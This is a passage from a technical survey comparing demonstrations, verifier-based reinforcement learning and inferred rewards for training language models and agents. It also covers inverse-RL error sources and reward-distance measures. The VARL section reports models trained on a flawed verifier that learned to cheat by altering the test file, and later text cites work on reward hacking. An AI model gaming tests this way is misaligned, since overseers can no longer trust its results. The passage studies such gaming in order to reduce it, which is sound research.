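The recovered shares range from 98% to 121%. SFT on the same answers, without any reasoning, left all four models slightly worse than before training. The expert's answers therefore did not help these models as text to copy, but they worked as well as a verifier for scoring the models' own reasoning. This is expected because the verifier in this study also checks the model's answer against the expert's.

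The result depends on how the model produces its answers. When it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the probability reward recovers 94% to 100%, but the log-probability reward recovers only 54% to 78%. The logarithm heavily penalises a near-zero probability for the right answer, so the model learns to spread its probability over several plausible answers. This does no harm if the model always takes the most probable token, but if it samples, it will sometimes pick one of the wrong answers.

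Cai and colleagues got much weaker results from similar rewards. Their best version scored 2.2% on Countdown, barely above the untrained model's 2.0%, and recovered 38%, 23% and 23% on DeepMath with the 1.5B, 3B and 7B models. They suggest that the starting model's probabilities carried too little information. On Countdown, the choice of reference answer probably also contributed, since reasoning that leads to a different correct expression may not make the expert's expression more probable.

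The log-probability reward also had a lower limit, so any expert answer with a probability below about 1 in 22,000 received the same minimum reward. Early progress on a long expression could therefore easily go unrewarded. The implementations and datasets differ too much to explain the DeepMath results with confidence.

Even when a question has only one right answer, the model and the expert can word it differently. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, finds that probability rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases. To address this, Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, propose showing the model the answer it has just written and measuring how much probability it then assigns to the expert's answer. If the model wrote 0.5 and the expert wrote 1/2, that probability should be high, so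 the model earns partial or nearly full credit without an exact match.

Ordinary verifiers make such mistakes too, especially outside mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, on questions from general subjects, a reward based on the average probability of the expert answer's tokens ranked answers that humans judged correct above those they judged wrong about 90% of the time. The figure was 61% for a verifier based on fixed rules and 69% for one that used a language model. In such subjects, training on the available verifier differs from training on the true reward, and a likelihood reward may outperform the verifier because it is closer to the true reward.

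On long answers, inferred rewards have the same limits as copying. If a model gives each token of a 200-token proof a probability of 90%, the whole proof has a probability of less than one in a billion, so the probability reward is practically zero whatever the model does. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested this reward on long proofs and general instructions, and it mostly failed to train the models. The log-probability reward trained them, but only to the level of SFT. On the proofs, the Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, so it was almost directly copying the expert's text.

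Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, at the start of training, the models gave the expert's answer a higher probability when their reasoning was shorter, which pushed them to stop reasoning. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the results worse. The researchers note that models trained with a related reward in earlier work eventually outperformed SFT on long answers, but with about ten times as much training.

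## When do perfect demonstrations teach more than the true reward?

Perfect demonstrations can teach more than the true reward when training is limited, as it always is in practice. The reward only scores what the learner tries, so the learner might never find a success that a demonstration would show it. With unlimited attempts and computation, a learner that trains on the true reward eventually finds the best policy available to it, so no other method can do better.

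### When every attempt fails

Suppose a language model solves a certain type of problem once in 10,000 attempts, and RLVR samples 16 answers per question. The probability that a group of 16 contains at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁶ ≈ 0.0016,

or about 0.16%. If one answer in 16 is right, its reward is 15/16 above the group's average, and the others are 1/16 below it. If all 16 are wrong, no answer differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from the question. With 100 questions per training step, only about one step in seven would contain a success. A dataset with one correct solution per question would supply 100 successes in every step.

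The problem shrinks quickly as the success rate rises. At a 1% success rate, about 15% of groups contain a correct answer, and at 10%, about 81% do.

Changing the algorithm doesn't help if no attempt at a question succeeds. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists four algorithms, including its own, that get no gradient in that case. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a run on a task the model could not do at all, where the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps.

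*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested several proposed remedies on a simple search problem, in which the model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and has to find the path from the centre to a given endpoint. With three short branches, a 1.5B model succeeded about 20% of the time before training, and all four algorithms learned the task. With ten branches of ten nodes, the model never succeeded and none of the algorithms learned anything. Two of them are designed to reward useful intermediate steps, but they judge a step by continuing from it several times and counting the successes, so every step gets the same value when every continuation fails.

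Adding easier graphs with five branches of five nodes solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. The choice of easier graphs mattered because a model trained with two-branch graphs learned to check only two branches, and one trained with very short branches learned to look up the answer without searching.

Easier problems can also slow learning on hard ones. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, collected mathematics problems that a 4B model had failed in all 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on 256 of these problems raised the model's success rate on them from 0.57% to 13.55%. When the researchers added 1,000 easy problems, the success rate on the hard ones reached only 2.24%, because training kept improving the answers to problems the model could already solve.

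Reinforcement learning could work on these problems without contradicting the graph result, because failing 128 times doesn't mean that success is impossible. A model with a 0.5% success rate has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row, so the collection probably included many problems that the model could occasionally solve.

### A task that demonstrations nearly solved

In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) found a large advantage for demonstrations. They generated 1,877 synthetic tasks about faulty AI training jobs. The model receives a job's settings, performance summaries and log excerpts, and has to name the fault, calculate quantities such as the true batch size, and correct the settings. A program checks each part and gives partial credit. For 1,200 of the tasks, the generator's gold answers served as demonstrations.

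In a pilot on the hard test tasks, a 3B model scored 0.311 before training and 0.314 after 15 steps of reinforcement learning. One pass of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) over the gold answers raised its score to 0.785.

The pilot was too short to show much about reinforcement learning. Each step used 16 tasks with eight attempts at each, so the pilot's 15 steps covered at most 240 of the 1,200 training tasks, while SFT used all of them. Sagtani and Garg therefore ran a longer study with 60 steps of reinforcement learning and two passes of SFT. They also tested the models on tasks with new wording and new variants of the faults.

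| Training | Hard tasks | Tasks with new variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.830 | 0.858 |

SFT's recovered share on the hard tasks is over 3,000%, mainly because reinforcement learning improved the score so little. Before the longer study, Sagtani and Garg had decided to judge the value of reinforcement learning after SFT on tasks with interacting faults and tasks that require calculations. In these two categories, it added 0.22 percentage points on the hard split (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on the new variants (0.02 to 0.68).

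Sixty steps is still a short training run, covering at most 960 tasks, less than one pass through the training set. The learning rate was also low, and each method was trained only once. This model learned much faster from demonstrations, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would have done after longer reinforcement learning. Sagtani and Garg limit their conclusion to this scale.

The partial credit makes the result more surprising, since the untrained model was already earning about a third of the available reward. The paper offers a hypothesis for the stage after SFT. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the SFT model had not fully mastered, it made the same mistake in all three test answers, so they received the same score. The model learns nothing from a group of answers with equal scores, whether they are all wrong or all half right. This doesn't explain why the untrained model improved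 so slowly.

### Finished proofs that made a model worse

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (October 2026), Ma, Zhang and colleagues got the opposite result with programs that come with a mathematical proof of correctness. They trained a 35B model on two tasks. In annotation repair, the model receives a correct program and writes the missing parts of the proof. In code generation, it writes both the program and the proof. It has up to 20 turns to submit an attempt, read the verifier's error messages and revise. The table shows the percentage of new programs that passed.

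| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| SFT on reference proofs | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, pass-or-fail reward | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, graded reward | 76.7 | 93.5 |

The graded reward gives credit for each part of the proof that the verifier accepts, plus a bonus for a complete proof. It can therefore rank attempts even when they all fail, which probably explains its large advantage in code generation. Both reinforcement learning runs for code generation used a second model to help complete the proofs. Without that help, the graded reward still reached 88.7%.

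The test sets contained only about 125 programs each, so the drop from 67.4% to 60.9% after SFT could be chance. The drop of almost 13 points in code generation is less likely to be. Ma and colleagues explain that a model can learn from finished proofs what a successful repair looks like, but not what to change after an attempt fails. Reinforcement learning let the model practice making those changes. During training, the share of code-generation episodes that succeeded after a failed first submission rose from 38% to 54%. The format of the demonstrations may also have hurt SFT, since the model learned to write a whole proof at once but the test allowed many turns.

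The demonstrations were still useful for building the reward. In annotation repair, the graded reward included hidden checks taken from the expert's reference proofs, which tested whether the model's own proof established the same intermediate facts.

Qu and colleagues found a similar contrast on their hard mathematics problems. They fine-tuned the model on complete human-written solutions to the test problems, and it still solved only 2.0% of them, compared with 13.55% after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning also lowered its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 48.1% to 33.9%. They attribute the damage to the difference between how people write up solutions and how the model reasons.

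They then used the same solutions as hints. The model continued from the opening part of a human solution and received reward only for its own continuation. This resembles restarting a learner in states that the expert visited. After training with hints on half of the questions, the model solved 15.5% of the hard problems without hints. When it sampled 16 answers per problem, at least one was right for 42.5% of problems, compared with 32.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

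### When the rules change

The influential study *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on rules that differed from those in training. In one task, a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the instructions explained the new rule. In a navigation task, the directions were compass points in training and left and right in the test.

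The researchers started from the same SFT checkpoint and spent equal computation on either more SFT or reinforcement learning. Under the new card rule, the success rate rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% with more SFT. In the text version of the navigation task, the percentage of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with more SFT.

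The title leaves out how much reinforcement learning depended on SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied it to the card game without any SFT first, every run failed, because the untrained model wrote long, unstructured replies from which the verifier couldn't extract an answer. Reinforcement learning also couldn't restore performance under new rules when it started from a checkpoint overtrained with SFT. More chances to revise answers also helped. The gain under the new card rule was about 0.5 percentage points with one verification step per puzzle and 6.0 with ten.

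*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the failure came from the prompts. The paper used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT on correct moves, a Qwen model failed completely when the instructions gave the four moves new names. With the same instructions, it succeeded 93% of the time when the scoring program still accepted the old names. The model could solve the puzzle, but it had learned to ignore the move names in the prompt because they never changed during training.

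Varying that part of the prompt fixed the problem in Sokoban. In the card game, it raised success from 23% to 71% when all face cards counted as 5. Harder variants required demonstrations of reasoning, as the card-game scores for Qwen2.5-7B (in percent) show.

| Training | Original rule | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 61 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 78 | 7 | 1 |
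| SFT on reasoning | 95 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 96 | 89 | 29 |
| Short SFT, then reinforcement learning | 93 | 80 | 22 |

SFT on reasoning with varied prompts beat reinforcement learning in all three columns. With a Llama model, reinforcement learning did better on five cards, 37% to 23%. However, the demonstrations were themselves produced using the true reward, so this isn't quite a comparison between the two. Lin and colleagues first trained a model by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, then kept only its correct answers as demonstrations.

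The same is true of most of the data in a more recent challenge. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per question did about as well at mathematics but worse on the other tasks. But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per question, and when SFT received as many, it caught up on the other tasks. SFT on a mixture of 90% solutions from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from a larger model did better than reinforcement learning.

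About 98,000 of the 138,000 solutions in the enlarged dataset had a wrong final answer, yet adding them improved the results. Hou and colleagues suggest that many still contained useful steps. They also found that larger datasets covered more of the rare solution methods, and that the model then used these methods on other tasks.

Some of the differences on the other tasks may reflect the format of the answers. A model trained with SFT on one solution per question from the larger model scored 1.1% on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, well below what guessing would give, probably because it didn't present its answers in the expected form.

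### What separates the cases

The untrained model's success rate determines whether reinforcement learning can get started, but it doesn't predict which method will do better. On Qu and colleagues' problems, the untrained model's success rate was 0.57%, and reinforcement learning still did much better than copying solutions. Partial credit can make up for a low success rate. On proofs for real software projects, Ma and colleagues' model started at 3.1% and reached 68.8% with partial credit. Sagtani and Garg's model also received partial credit but barely improved, though its training run was much shorter.

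The content of the demonstrations seems to matter more. The clearest evidence comes from the card game, where Lin and colleagues changed the demonstrations but kept the model and the puzzles the same. Under the new card values, SFT on answers reached 6% and SFT on reasoning reached 86%. A finished answer is enough when the model can learn a reliable calculation that leads to it. This was probably true of Sagtani and Garg's tasks, where the gold answers also included some of the intermediate quantities. Proofs and hard mathematics problems require the model to notice when an approach is failing and try another, and polished solutions leave those steps out.

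Demonstrations that include written reasoning don't always teach more than the reward. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with SFT on synthetic explanations, using tasks that involve finding the best explanation of some evidence. Reinforcement learning did better on every held-out task with one model and on nine of eleven with another. The quality of the synthetic explanations may have limited SFT. The human solutions that Qu and colleagues used also contained reasoning, but in a form their model could not easily imitate.

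The answer also depends on how the test differs from training. Sagtani and Garg's new variants came from the same generator as the training tasks, so SFT's score of 0.855 is weak evidence about how it would do on a different kind of problem. When a test changes the rules, SFT needs demonstrations that vary in the same respect. Reinforcement learning with a fixed prompt handled such changes better in Chu and colleagues' experiments, but they still hurt its performance. In Lin and colleagues' Sokoban tests, the success rate of the reinforcement-trained Qwen model fell from 90% to between 55% and 76% when the moves had new names.

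### Combining a verifier with demonstrations

A verifier may also leave out something that people want, and demonstrations can then teach the learner things that the available reward does not cover. VARL, the method that Damani and colleagues proposed in July 2026, combines the two. If v is 1 for an output that passes the verifier and 0 otherwise, and D is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the output came from the demonstrations, the reward is

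r = v × D.

A wrong answer earns nothing however human it looks, and a correct answer earns more if it resembles the demonstrations.

In bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the verifier alone did. The gain came from the verifier. The classifier did not improve accuracy on its own, but it kept the edits small. Models trained on the verifier alone tended to rewrite the whole program, even though they were prompted not to.

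For short stories, a language model judge replaced the verifier and compared each story with a human one. VARL raised the trained model's win rate from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate but much less varied stories. More than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human stories.

The largest benefit came in the programming version of Countdown, where the model can satisfy the flawed verifier by altering the test file. Training on this verifier alone taught the model to cheat, and cheating stayed above 96% even with penalties for moving away from the SFT model. With VARL, cheating fell to about 1%, and the percentage of puzzles the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%.

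This worked even though one demonstration in ten also cheated. Suppose the classifier's only input is whether an answer cheats, and nine in ten of the model's passing answers cheat. The best estimate of the probability that an answer came from the demonstrations is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 for a cheating answer and 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9 for an honest one, so an honest answer earns nine times as much reward as a cheating one. The classifier penalises cheating only when it is more common in the model's answers than in the demonstrations, so this method would not work if most of the demonstrations cheated.

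When Damani and colleagues added the two signals instead of multiplying them, a cheating answer could still get the verifier's full point, and performance on the puzzles was much worse. They also trained a model with a verifier that used the original test file, so its verdict was the true reward. That model solved slightly more puzzles than VARL did.

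## How can the causes of a gap be told apart?

Four causes can make an agent trained on an inferred reward score below one trained on the true reward, and each has a control that isolates it.

| Error | Cause | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The behaviour fits more than one reward | Unlimited demonstrations, a correct model and exact planning |
| Estimation | There are too few demonstrations | More demonstrations, until the score stops rising |
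| Model | The algorithm cannot represent the true reward, or assumes the wrong kind of demonstrator | A reward class known to contain the true reward, and a simulated demonstrator |
| Optimisation | Training does not find the best policy for its reward | Exact planning, or the same optimiser run on the true reward |

Exact planning means calculating the best policy for a reward directly, which is possible when there are few enough states to list.

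### Splitting up a gap of 14 points

Suppose researchers infer a robot vacuum cleaner's reward from demonstrations in one flat, then test it in a flat with a different layout. The scores below are invented, with 100 as the best possible return. The algorithm can represent the true reward and has a correct model of the demonstrator, so there is no model error.

| | True reward | Inferred reward, unlimited demonstrations | Inferred reward, few demonstrations |
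|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planning | 100 | 94 | 88 |
| Practical training | 90 | not run | 76 |

An ordinary experiment would produce only the 90 and the 76. The other three scores split the gap between them into parts:

90 − 76 = (100 − 94) + (94 − 88) + [(88 − 76) − (100 − 90)] = 6 + 6 + 2.

Six points are identification error, since they remain with unlimited demonstrations and exact planning. Another 6 are estimation error. Practical training loses 12 points on the inferred reward and 10 on the true reward, so it adds only 2 points to the gap. Attributing all 14 points to information missing from behaviour would overstate that 6-point loss by more than a factor of two.

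To check whether the algorithm's reward class is too narrow, researchers can repeat the test with a class that they know contains the true reward. If the score rose from 94 to 97, three points of the six-point gap would be model error and the other three would be identification error.

The identification error also depends on how the algorithm chooses among the rewards that fit the behaviour. On the lava map, for example, the wrong guess about the penalty lowered the score by 19 points, and the right one didn't lower it. To measure how much the behaviour alone leaves undetermined, researchers can plan with many of these rewards and report the best and worst results.

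The additional optimisation error can be negative, because an inferred reward may give more guidance along the way than the true one. In Luo and colleagues' experiments with changed gravity, for example, agents trained on inferred rewards learned faster than those trained on the true reward.

In a small environment, researchers can simulate unlimited demonstrations by giving the algorithm the expert's exact policy. In a larger one, they can keep adding demonstrations until the score levels off, though the remaining loss includes identification, model and optimisation error.

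Exact planning is impossible for a walking robot or a language model, but a simpler check is to score both the agent and the expert with the inferred reward. If the expert scores higher, a better policy for that reward exists and the optimiser failed to find it. If the agent scores at least as high as the expert but does badly under the true reward, the inferred reward is wrong. R-AIRL's learned reward could rise without a lasting gain in accuracy, which points to an error in the reward.

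### Changing the demonstrator while planning stays exact

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, used several of these controls. They simulated demonstrators on random 14 by 14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Their algorithm received a demonstrator's policy for a grid and a planner, a program that predicts what the demonstrator would do for a given reward. It adjusted a candidate reward until the planner's predictions matched the policy. An agent then planned optimally for the inferred reward, and its score was the percentage of the maximum true reward that it earned.

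This design removes optimisation error, and it leaves little estimation error because the algorithm is given the action the demonstrator would take in every square. With an optimal demonstrator and an exact planner, the agent earned 98.1% of the maximum. When a neural network replaced the exact planner, two versions of the method earned 86.9% and 86.2%. The demonstrator's behaviour was the same, so about 11 or 12 points of the loss came from the network's inaccurate predictions, which act like a wrong model of the demonstrator.

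The remaining loss of 1.9 points is small partly because the agent apparently planned in the same grid as the demonstrator. An unfamiliar grid could have exposed more identification error.

The experiment also included biased demonstrators. The exact planner always assumed near-optimal behaviour. The neural planner was first trained on 7,000 grids with known rewards to learn how each demonstrator behaved, and was then used to help infer the rewards in 1,000 others.

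| Demonstrator | Exact planner | Learned neural planner |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1% | 86.9% |
| Overconfident about the likeliest outcome | 97.5% | 82.1% |
| Short-sighted | 87.5% | 81.0% |
| Noisy | 8.7% | 91.4% |
| Noisy and short-sighted | 83.4% | 95.6% |
| Average of all 12 demonstrators | 71.9% | 89.5% |

The learned planner earned 91.4% from the noisy demonstrator's policy, so the policy contained enough information to earn that much. The exact planner's low score of 8.7% is therefore almost entirely due to model error. Shah and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracy of neural planners outweighs the benefit of learning a demonstrator's biases. Their appendix supports this for the six demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner always did better, but with noise the learned planner did better in five of six cases.

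A fully flexible planner would not solve the problem, because it replaces model error with identification error. A demonstrator who maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who minimises its negative, so you cannot tell from behaviour alone which of the two rewards is the true one. When Shah and colleagues trained the planner and the rewards together, without first training the planner to be near-optimal, the agent earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward.

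Yet this version was the best at predicting the optimal demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved. It was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 25.7% for the exact planner, whose inferred reward had earned 98.1%. Many squares have several optimal actions, which lowers the accuracy of any method, but good predictions of an expert's behaviour are still poor evidence that the inferred reward is right.

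### How much data estimation error takes to remove

Metelli and colleagues prove how many samples an algorithm needs to estimate the whole feasible reward set. Their algorithm has a simulator, so it can try any action in any state, observe the outcome and ask what the expert would do there. In the worst case, the number of samples is at least on the order of

(H³SA / ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, ε the largest permitted error in any single reward and δ the permitted probability of failure. Sampling every state and action equally often is enough to reach this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. If the dynamics are the same at every step, H² replaces H³.

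With 25 states, four actions, a horizon of 20 and dynamics that are the same at every step, estimating the feasible set to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 12 billion samples, ignoring constant factors. Nearly all of these samples are needed to estimate the dynamics, since the bound holds even if the algorithm already knows the expert's policy. The formula for the feasible set uses that policy only to identify which actions the expert ever takes. If the dynamics were known and the expert always took the same action in a given state at a given step, 500 observations, one for each state and step, would determine the set exactly.

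Restricting the rewards can increase estimation error even when it reduces identification error. Suppose one action leads to a red room 50.1% of the time and to a blue room otherwise, a second action leads to each room half the time, and the expert chooses the first. If the reward depends only on the room, red must be worth at least as much as blue. But estimating the 50.1% as 49.9% would reverse that inference. Metelli and colleagues use this kind of example to show that a tiny error in the estimated dynamics can greatly change a restricted feasible set.

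Most applications have no simulator that can start from any state. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* gives a guarantee for an algorithm that has only recordings of complete expert runs. The algorithm needs at most on the order of H³S²/ε² runs, ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the horizon, S is the number of states, and ε is the permitted error in expected future reward, averaged over the states the expert visits. With 25 states, a horizon of 20, and a permitted error of one point, that is about five million runs, ignoring constants as well. The guarantee for behaviour cloning, which learns only one policy rather than estimating a whole set of rewards, needed about 4,400 demonstrations for a loss below one point.

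An error that is small on the expert's path could be large elsewhere, and an agent that plans on the estimate might go there. The algorithm prevents this by being pessimistic. It subtracts a penalty wherever data are scarce, so that with high probability the estimated reward never exceeds the reward it is estimating. If the estimate is also accurate to within ε for an optimal policy, then

true return of the planned policy ≥ its estimated return ≥ estimated return of the optimal policy ≥ true return of the optimal policy − ε.

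The first step follows from pessimism and the second from exact planning. But the "true" reward here is whichever member of the feasible set the algorithm is meant to estimate. If the expert's reward is a different member of that set, the planned policy can still do badly in a new environment.

When there are too many states to list, even estimating the feasible set becomes impractical. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that this remains true when the rewards and dynamics are weighted sums of known features. They suggest grading each candidate reward r by how far the expert falls short of the best possible return under it:

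J*(r) − J(π_E, r).

On the lava map, a bonus of 3 for crossing the lava would make that route worth 10, so the expert, who earns 8, would fall short by 2. The amount of data needed to calculate this grade depends on the number of features, d, and not on the number of states. The grade doesn't reduce identification error, though, because lava penalties of 0 and 20 both leave the expert with no shortfall and so receive the same perfect grade.

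### Why a shorter planning horizon can help

A wrong model can sometimes reduce the total error. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study algorithms that infer a reward with a discount factor γ below the expert's true one, γ₀. A lower γ makes the algorithm plan less far ahead. With N recorded state-action pairs, they bound the loss by

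[2R/(1 − γ)²] · √(log(S·M/δ) / (2N)) + R(γ₀ − γ) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)],

where R is the largest possible reward for one step and M the number of policies that can be optimal with discount factor γ.

The first term, estimation error, falls as γ decreases, partly because fewer policies can then be optimal, which leaves the algorithm fewer ways to overfit. The second term is the loss from planning with the wrong discount factor, and it is zero when γ equals γ₀. The best γ may therefore lie between 0 and γ₀.

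Xu and colleagues tested this on four types of grid task in which the true discount factor was 0.99. For two inference algorithms and every amount of data they tried, the best discount factor was below 0.99. They could find the best factor without knowing the true reward by inferring a reward from 80% of the data and checking how well the resulting policy predicted the rest.

The theorem predicts the direction of the trade-off better than its size. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 adds 90R to the bound, when the largest possible return is 100R. The theorem suggests that the best discount factor should rise steadily as data accumulate, but in the experiments it started high, fell and then rose again. Xu and colleagues suggest that with very little data, planning far ahead helps the algorithm generalize to unfamiliar states.

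They scored each policy by the number of states where its action differed from the expert's, so the results don't show how much a shorter horizon increases return. The results do show that using the expert's true discount factor is not a neutral control. A researcher who varies the number of demonstrations should choose a new discount factor for each amount of data. Otherwise, the measured estimation error will include avoidable overfitting.

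### Training a new agent on the frozen reward

Another way to check a reward is to freeze it and train a new agent on it. Ni and colleagues' rewards passed this test. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) found that AIRL's rewards failed it in a maze where a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The agents trained alongside the two versions of AIRL's reward scored −5.43 and −5.05, about the same as the −5.19 from training on the true reward, but new agents trained on the frozen rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7.

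The same training procedure worked on the true reward and on two rewards inferred from other kinds of data, so a generally weak optimiser cannot explain the failure. Gleave and colleagues suggest that AIRL's rewards were reasonable in the states the original agents visited but misleading in the states a new agent visits while it learns.

Data that concentrate on good behaviour may make such failures more likely. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied rewards learned from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. In HalfCheetah, they varied how long the agent practised between rounds of comparisons. With more practice, the original agent did better, but agents retrained on the learned reward did worse. The clips from the longest practice runs mostly showed high-scoring behaviour, so the reward model probably had little information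 about how to improve from a bad start. Perfect demonstrations show only good behaviour, though adversarial methods also train on the learner's own early mistakes.

A second environment had two rooms, and the true reward was for staying in the inner one. McKinney and colleagues calculated the new agents' policies directly, which rules out ordinary optimisation failure. Some of these agents still earned almost nothing, because the reward networks gave unexpectedly high rewards in parts of the outer room that the data hardly covered. Averaging five networks removed these failures without changing the original agents' performance.

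Retraining in the original environment can also fail to expose a bad reward. On the lava map, a new agent trained with the wrong penalty still takes the short route, so the identification error appears only when somebody closes that route.

If retraining is too short, it can also miss a later drop in performance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes rewards that trained new agents to near-optimal performance in simulations of traffic, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the researchers had used to learn the reward.

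### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If researchers know the true reward, they can compare it with the inferred one without training an agent. Subtracting one from the other is not enough, because the two may differ only by harmless rescaling or potential shaping. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the measure that Gleave and colleagues proposed, first converts each reward to a standard form:

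C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving state s by 5, the term −R(s, A, S′) rises by 5 on average, so the change cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of moves and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

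The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 if they differ only by scale and shaping, and 1 if they are opposites. Gleave and colleagues give an example of two rewards on a small grid that favour the same route when moves never slip, so retraining there would reveal no difference. When moves can slip, one of the rewards makes a detour around a cliff worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, which reflects this difference.

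The measured distance depends on which moves the sample contains. The table gives distances from the true reward in the maze, computed from runs by a random policy, the expert, and a mixture of the two. Gleave and colleagues constructed the "mirage" reward to make the measure fail. It equals the true reward except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the real goal.

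| Reward | Random runs | Expert runs | Mixture | New agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The mirage reward looks almost perfect on the expert's runs, but an agent trained on it does about as badly as one trained on AIRL's rewards. The expert never goes near the false goal, and random runs rarely do. Runs that mix expert and random actions reach it because the expert's actions get the agent around the wall and the random ones take it off the usual path.

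This flaw can also arise without anyone designing it. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a network learned to predict the true reward for moves from an expert's runs in a grid world. It predicted those rewards well, but in a changed version of the grid it would have led an agent to an object that destroys the goal, giving a true return of zero. The network had been given the true reward for every move in its training data, so the failure came from the narrow range of those moves and not from the difficulty of inferring a reward from behaviour.

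But wider coverage can make the distance between two rewards large because of errors that no agent would encounter. EPIC pairs states at random to compute its standard form, so it includes moves that can never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can give inaccurate values for moves unlike those in its training data.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, take the dynamics into account. In one version of their measure, the standard form is

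C(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ now follows the real dynamics and V is the expected return of some fixed policy, such as a random one. Averaging over S′ also removes differences in how a reward divides its value among chance outcomes. After rescaling, the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* uses a version that runs from 0 to 1, on which almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart.

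Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. In small random environments, STARC's correlation with the actual loss was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates from samples are less reliable. In Reacher, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order, so they are more useful for comparing methods than for judging one reward alone.

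A large STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards does not necessarily mean that an agent will lose any reward. Suppose the true penalty for lava is 20 and the inferred penalty is 2,000. An agent that plans exactly takes the short route under both rewards, or the detour if the short route is closed, so it loses nothing. But a policy that takes the short route and strays across the lava once in a hundred runs earns 7.79 under the true reward and about −12 under the inferred one, while the detour earns 6 under both. The two rewards therefore rank these policies differently, and the STARC distance is above zero.

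EPIC and STARC exclude optimisation error, but a single distance combines the other three causes. To separate them, researchers can recalculate the distance as they add demonstrations and again with a correct model of the demonstrator, just as they would with the returns.
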